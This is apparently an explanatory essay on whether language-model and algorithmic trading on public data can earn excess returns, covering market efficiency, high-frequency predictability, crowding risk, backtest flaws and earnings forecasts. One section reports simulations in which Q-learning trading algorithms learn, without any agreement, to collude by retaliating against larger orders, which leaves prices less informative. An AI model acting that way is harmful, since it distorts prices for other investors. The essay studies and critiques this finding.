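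None of these trading records comes from the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't establish an upper limit on what language models can do. In the headline study, the more capable models earned more. Barton and colleagues ran the only comparison that included a more recent leading model. They gave Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen models 416 situations saved from their cryptocurrency agents. The quality of the three models' decisions was statistically indistinguishable, although Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheaper Qwen model. But these were short-term cryptocurrency trades, which offer no company accounts or earnings calls for a more capable model to interpret better.

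## What the argument implies for a model trained on public data

Suppose an investor trains a model on prices, company accounts and news that anyone can obtain, and the model forecasts that a share will rise. The argument against trading on this forecast has three premises:

1. The model uses only data that its competitors also have.
2. The competitors extract the same forecast from those data.
3. They have enough capital to act on it, and they trade before the model does or at the same time.

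If all three are true and the competitors compete with one another, the price already reflects the forecast, and the investor would earn only the normal return for the risk taken.

The first premise is often only roughly true. Anyone can buy a database of card payments, but many investors don't, and Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that those who pay for information must earn some return on it. The capital in the third premise can also run out, sometimes just when prices are most wrong. A better model mainly challenges the second premise, because firms with identical data can process them very differently.

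### Skill relative to the market

Let $v$ be what a share will turn out to be worth, $p$ its price today and $f$ the model's forecast of $v$. If the model makes full use of its data, including the price, its error $v - f$ is uncorrelated with the gap $f - p$, and hence

$$\operatorname{Var}(v-p) = \operatorname{Var}(f-p) + \operatorname{Var}(v-f)$$

The left side is the variance of the buyer's gain. The model can forecast only the part $f - p$, so its R² is

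$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(v-f)}{\operatorname{Var}(v-p)}$$

Suppose the price typically misses the share's eventual value by 10 dollars and the model misses it by 9.95. The model's R² is 1 percent, which could be worth a lot of money. Ten years later, both typically miss by 5 dollars. The model has become twice as accurate, but its R² is zero because the price is now equally accurate. Whether a model can make money therefore depends on how accurate it is compared with the market, not on its accuracy alone.

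A model can also be useful without being more accurate than the price, if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the model and the price both typically miss by 10 dollars, but their errors have a correlation of 0.98 instead of 1. The average of the two forecasts typically misses by 9.95 dollars, and the R² is again 1 percent.

The profit from a forecast also depends on how many people have it. In the simple model of competition without trading costs, one trader who knows that a share will rise by 1 percent makes 25,000 dollars. If a million traders know it, they make about 10 cents in total. A firm that builds a better model and keeps it private can therefore profit until others match it. If it sells the same model to everyone, its customers will mostly compete the profit away, even though the forecasts are as accurate as before.

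### Seconds and milliseconds

The third premise requires competitors to trade at least as early as the model, a condition that is hard to meet over very short periods. In *How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?* (2022), Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues studied 101 large US stocks on all 505 trading days of 2019 and 2020. They calculated 13 measures of recent trades and quotes, such as whether traders had mostly been buying or selling, over nine time windows, for a total of 117 predictors. Each day they used the previous five days of data to train random forests and a regression that drops weak predictors.

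| Forecast | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Next 5 seconds, median stock | 10.5% |
| Next 30 seconds, median stock | about 4% |
| Next 5 seconds, Intel | 14% |
| Same, but with data 10 milliseconds old | 2.5% |

The forecasts correctly predicted the direction of the 5-second return about 64 percent of the time, and every stock was predictable. The predictability disappeared within three to five minutes. *Price predictability at ultra-high frequency* (2023), which used a statistical test of randomness, found that it faded even sooner. The test detected predictability in Intel's returns over two trades on 44 days, but in its returns over ten trades on only one day.

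These figures are much higher than the R² of monthly forecasts, but a trader could not have earned all of the predicted return. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues measured returns from the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices to the average price of the trades that followed. Suppose a trader can buy a share at 8.11 dollars and sell it at 8.10. If the next few trades are all purchases at 8.11, the measured return is 0.06 percent, although neither quote has moved and someone who bought at 8.11 would have gained nothing. This may be one reason Ford was the most predictable stock, with an R² of 48 percent and an average price of 8.10 dollars. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues attribute Ford's predictability to the minimum price change of one cent, which is large relative to such a low price and makes changes easier to predict.

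The forecasts are most useful to people who don't have to pay the gap between buying and selling prices. A market maker can use them to cancel an offer to sell just before the price rises, and a pension fund that has already decided to buy can use them to choose when. Virtu Financial, a high-frequency trading firm, reported only one losing day in 1,238. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues find it implausible that such firms could earn so much without some ability to predict prices.

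All the data in the study were available to anyone, but a delay of a hundredth of a second removed most of their value. Trading firms have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on microwave towers to save about half a millisecond between New York and Chicago. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues expect this predictability to last because the technology is so expensive that few firms can compete, but they expect competition to remove slower patterns. A language model that takes a second to read a headline is a hundred times too slow for the fast patterns, so it has to find patterns that remain after the fastest traders have acted.

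### When algorithms stop competing

Competitors may also choose to leave part of a profit untaken. In the simple model of competition, two traders know that a share will rise by 1 percent, and each million dollars of purchases uses up 0.1 percentage points of that rise.

| What they do | First trader buys | Second trader buys | Rise left | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
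| Both compete | $3.33 million | $3.33 million | 0.33% | $11,111 | $11,111 |
| Both hold back | $2.50 million | $2.50 million | 0.50% | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Only the second holds back | $3.75 million | $2.50 million | 0.375% | $14,063 | $9,375 |

If the traders meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can deter each from buying more while the other holds back. A trader who does so gains 1,563 dollars once, but gives up a total of 2,778 dollars if both then compete for two rounds.

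Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether algorithms could learn to hold back without any agreement. In their simulations, two traders know what an asset is worth and trade it against people who don't. Each trader uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,x)$ of how much an order of size $x$ will earn, now and later, in situation $s$. The situation consists of the asset's value in this round and its price and value in the last one. After each round, the algorithm updates one entry:

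$$Q(s,x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x) + \alpha\Big[\pi + \rho\max_{x'}Q(s',x')\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the next situation, $\rho$ is the weight on future profits (0.95) and $\alpha$ is the rate at which old results lose weight (0.01). At first the algorithm mostly tries orders at random, but later it nearly always places the order with the highest estimate.

When random trading by others was light and many investors ignored news about the asset's value, the algorithms earned about 10 percent more than they would have by competing, which was three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could have made. They had learned to retaliate against larger orders. When the researchers forced one algorithm to place a larger order for a single round, it earned more and its rival earned less. In the next round both traded heavily and earned less than usual, then gradually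 returned to smaller orders. When the researchers hid the previous round's price so the algorithms could not react to it, the extra profit disappeared. This is strong evidence that retaliation kept the orders small.

When random trading was heavy, the algorithms traded cautiously for a different reason. Profits from large orders vary more than profits from small ones. After a few unlucky losses, an algorithm underestimates the profit from large orders and stops placing them, so it never corrects the estimate. After lucky gains, it keeps placing them until the estimate falls to its correct level. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and the algorithm ends up too cautious. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of learned retaliation. In both cases prices contain less information and stay further from the asset's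 value.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and that, by the Wharton paper's own account, there was none. The objection matters legally, but the effect on prices is the same whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

It is less clear that the result carries over to real markets. The simulated traders had private information that only one rival shared, while thousands of firms can analyze public data. Dou and colleagues' own theory predicts that holding back becomes harder as the number of traders grows. They also gave all the algorithms identical settings. Learning took 20 million to 50 billion rounds. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take 3 to 8,500 years, though a firm could train its algorithms in a simulator first.

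Dou's *Discussion*, a set of slides about Lopez-Lira and Tang's study of news headlines, applies the same idea to public data: the traders who learn fastest may trade slowly to protect their joint profit. If they do, part of each pattern will survive even though many firms know about it. A newcomer could then profit by trading more heavily until the others respond.

### Many traders, one model

The second premise becomes more plausible when competitors use the same model. Dou expects traders to choose the most powerful language model and the most informative public data, and therefore to act on the same signals in the same way. Their trades remove the profit when the model is right, but push the price away from the share's value when it is wrong. Anyone whose model makes different mistakes can then profit from the correction.

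Giving one model many roles does not necessarily make its choices more varied. According to QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026), Steven Edwards used GPT-4o to create 100 imaginary investors with different philosophies, such as buying cheap stocks or going against the crowd. Each picked 50 US stocks, and Edwards formed a portfolio of the 50 they named most often. The portfolio shared 92 percent of its stocks with a list that GPT-4o produced from a single neutral request, and 25 of the investors reproduced about 88 percent of the portfolio.

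The individual lists varied more than these percentages suggest, since the 100 investors named 1,059 different stocks in total. The similarity is in their most popular choices, which were all in the S&P 500 and, in Edwards's view, were the companies that get the most media coverage. The test used only one model and gave it no news or accounts to analyze. It is good evidence that prompting one model in many ways doesn't produce independent opinions, but it doesn't show how similar the trades of different firms' models would be.

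The consensus portfolio, weighted by market value, returned 29.5 percent a year over 561 trading days from January 2024, compared with 15.3 percent for an S&P 500 fund. Its alpha was about 10 percent a year, with a t-statistic of 3.27. Edwards attributes this mostly to large technology companies, which did very well in those years. Any GPT-4o user could have requested the same portfolio, so it is unlikely to have reflected information that the market had missed.

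Holding much the same portfolio as other funds is also risky, even if the forecasts behind it are right. In August 2007, many hedge funds that used computer models to buy some US stocks and short others lost large sums within a few days, although they had hedged against market-wide movements. Amir Khandani and Lo later argued that one or more large funds had probably sold similar positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash. Prices moved against everyone else who held those positions, and some of the other funds had to sell too. Much of the loss reversed before the end of the week, which fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies.

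Suppose ten funds each hold the same 100-million-dollar portfolio, bought with 20 million from clients and 80 million of borrowed money. One fund sells everything, which lowers the portfolio's value by 2 percent. Each of the other nine loses 2 million dollars, a tenth of its clients' money. If lenders limit each fund's borrowing to four times its clients' remaining money, each must sell 8 million dollars' worth to repay the excess. Together they sell 72 million, which lowers the value by about another 1.4 percent and forces further sales.

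If a model was trained on years in which few funds held these positions, its training data would contain no sign of this danger. The low correlation among AI-driven hedge funds is somewhat reassuring, but correlations measured in calm periods can rise sharply when several funds have to sell at once.

### Training on a market that keeps learning

A model that forecasts returns learns from prices that its competitors helped to set. When those competitors retrain their own models, the relationship it has learned can disappear even if nothing has changed at the companies.

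Suppose that in the training data, a share's price reached only 106 dollars on the first day after news that made it worth 110, so the model learns to predict a further rise of 4 dollars. Then competitors adopt better models, and the price reaches 109.50 on the first day. The old model still predicts a rise of 4 dollars, but only 50 cents remain. It might do better if it instead estimated the share's value and compared that with the current price, but to earn the last 50 cents, its estimate would have to be accurate to within half a percent.

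Training only on recent data keeps the model up to date but leaves less evidence that it works. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 needs nearly four years of returns for its expected t-statistic to reach 1.96. Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, points out that developers may replace a language model long before then. If they replace it every six months, a strategy would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.8 to reach that threshold in time. Simonian suggests that investors freeze a version of the model to test it properly, but a frozen model falls behind its competitors.

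A backtest also omits the effect of the model's own trades on prices. Suppose the model correctly forecasts that a stock will rise 1 percent, and each million dollars of purchases pushes the price up by 0.1 percentage points of that rise. After $10 million of purchases, none of the forecast rise is left to earn.

| Amount bought | Profit in the backtest | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $9,000 |
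| $5 million | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $0 |

The backtest treats past prices as fixed, so the profit keeps growing with the size of the purchase. In a real market, the profit is greatest for a purchase of 5 million dollars and disappears at 10 million. Live tests with simulated money have the same flaw. Researchers can subtract an estimate of the price impact, but they can't reconstruct how competitors would have responded to the trades or what those competitors would have learned. Küçükoğlu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Beat the Random Walk?*, therefore distinguishes patterns that a statistician can detect from those that a trading agent can profit from after costs and changes in the market.

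### The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis

In August 2026, the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, published Simonian's report. Its central claim, the Algorithmic Market Hypothesis, is that "current prices reflect the dominant algorithmic interpretation of information." On this view, if most trading models classify a company's announcement as good news, the price will rise even if that classification is wrong.

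Simonian expects traders to keep disagreeing even when they have the same public data. A model that analyzes prices and trading volumes sees something different from one that reads earnings calls. In the report's notation, slightly simplified, the market is inefficient whenever

$$\big|E[V \mid \text{text}] - E[V \mid \text{price patterns}]\big| > \text{trading costs}$$

where $V$ is the company's value. But this condition does not establish that the market is inefficient. Suppose the text model values a share at 110 dollars, the price model values it at 100, and the share trades at 110. The models disagree by 10 dollars, yet buying on the text model's forecast would earn nothing. For somebody to profit, the price has to differ from the best forecast that traders could make with all the data, not just from the forecast of one limited model.

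The argument about false patterns is more convincing. AI lets investors search thousands of possible signals at almost no cost, but checking which ones are real is still expensive. Simonian concludes that investors must be able to earn enough profit to cover the cost of checking, just as they must be able to cover the cost of research in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Investors who skip the checks may even make a false signal look real for a while, because their own trades move the price in the direction they predicted.

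Simonian also proposes a formula for how quickly the alpha from a text-based signal fades:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_0\,e^{-\lambda t}\,(1 - A_t)$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the initial alpha, $\lambda$ is the speed at which prices adjust to the pattern, and $A_t$ measures how widely investors have adopted similar strategies by year $t$. If $\lambda$ is 0.3 and $A_t$ reaches 0.4 after two years, the signal has 0.55 × 0.6, or 33 percent, of its alpha left. The report assumes this formula and illustrates it with invented numbers instead of estimating it from market data. The formula may also count the same effect twice, since prices usually adjust to a pattern because more investors trade on it.

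In the most extreme scenario, models mainly predict one another's trades, and prices stop reflecting companies' performance. Simonian accepts that there is a limit to this, because betting against the gap between price and value would become more profitable as it widened, and companies would eventually pay out cash or be sold. Ezratty and colleagues' finding that share prices still predicted companies' later cash flow also counts against the scenario, though their data end in 2024. The report recommends that firms reward their models for making different predictions from one another and test how they would perform if many traders sold at once. These measures would help in another sell-off like that of August 2007 even if the larger theory is wrong.

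### What a model can still forecast

Competition removes only forecasts that tell traders to buy or sell at a profit, so a model trained on public data can still predict many other things, most clearly volatility. A fund that wants its own volatility to be 10 percent a year can hold half its money in shares when it expects the market's volatility to be 20 percent, and a quarter when it expects 40 percent. The forecast can be useful even if it is no better than anyone else's. But if many funds follow the same rule, they will all sell shares when volatility rises, which could push prices down and make the market even more volatile.

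A model may also be able to forecast risk premia. These can stay predictable even if every model forecasts them, because they compensate investors for bearing risk. The main difficulty is the small sample, since decades of data contain only a few recessions.

Forecasts of company earnings are easier to test because every company reports its results each quarter. Roberts (2026), in *AI beats analysts in predicting quarterly earnings, study shows*, challenged the AI company Samaya to forecast the quarterly earnings or revenue of 50 large companies at least a day before they reported. Samaya's model used public filings, news and interview transcripts. Its forecasts were closer to the reported results than the average Wall Street analyst forecast for 40 of the 50 companies.

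If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a result this good would occur about once in 84,000 tries. The comparisons were not independent, because all the companies reported within two weeks and the same economic surprises affected many of them. Companies also tend to report slightly better earnings than analysts predict, so a rule that raised every analyst forecast a little might also have won often. A fairer test would compare Samaya with that rule over several quarters.

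Even a real advantage over the analysts might not be profitable. Samaya predicted that the software company Palantir would report revenue of $2.30 billion, while analysts expected $2.18 billion. Palantir reported $2.31 billion. If investors had already priced the shares for revenue of $2.30 billion, someone who bought them on Samaya's forecast would have gained almost nothing from its accuracy.
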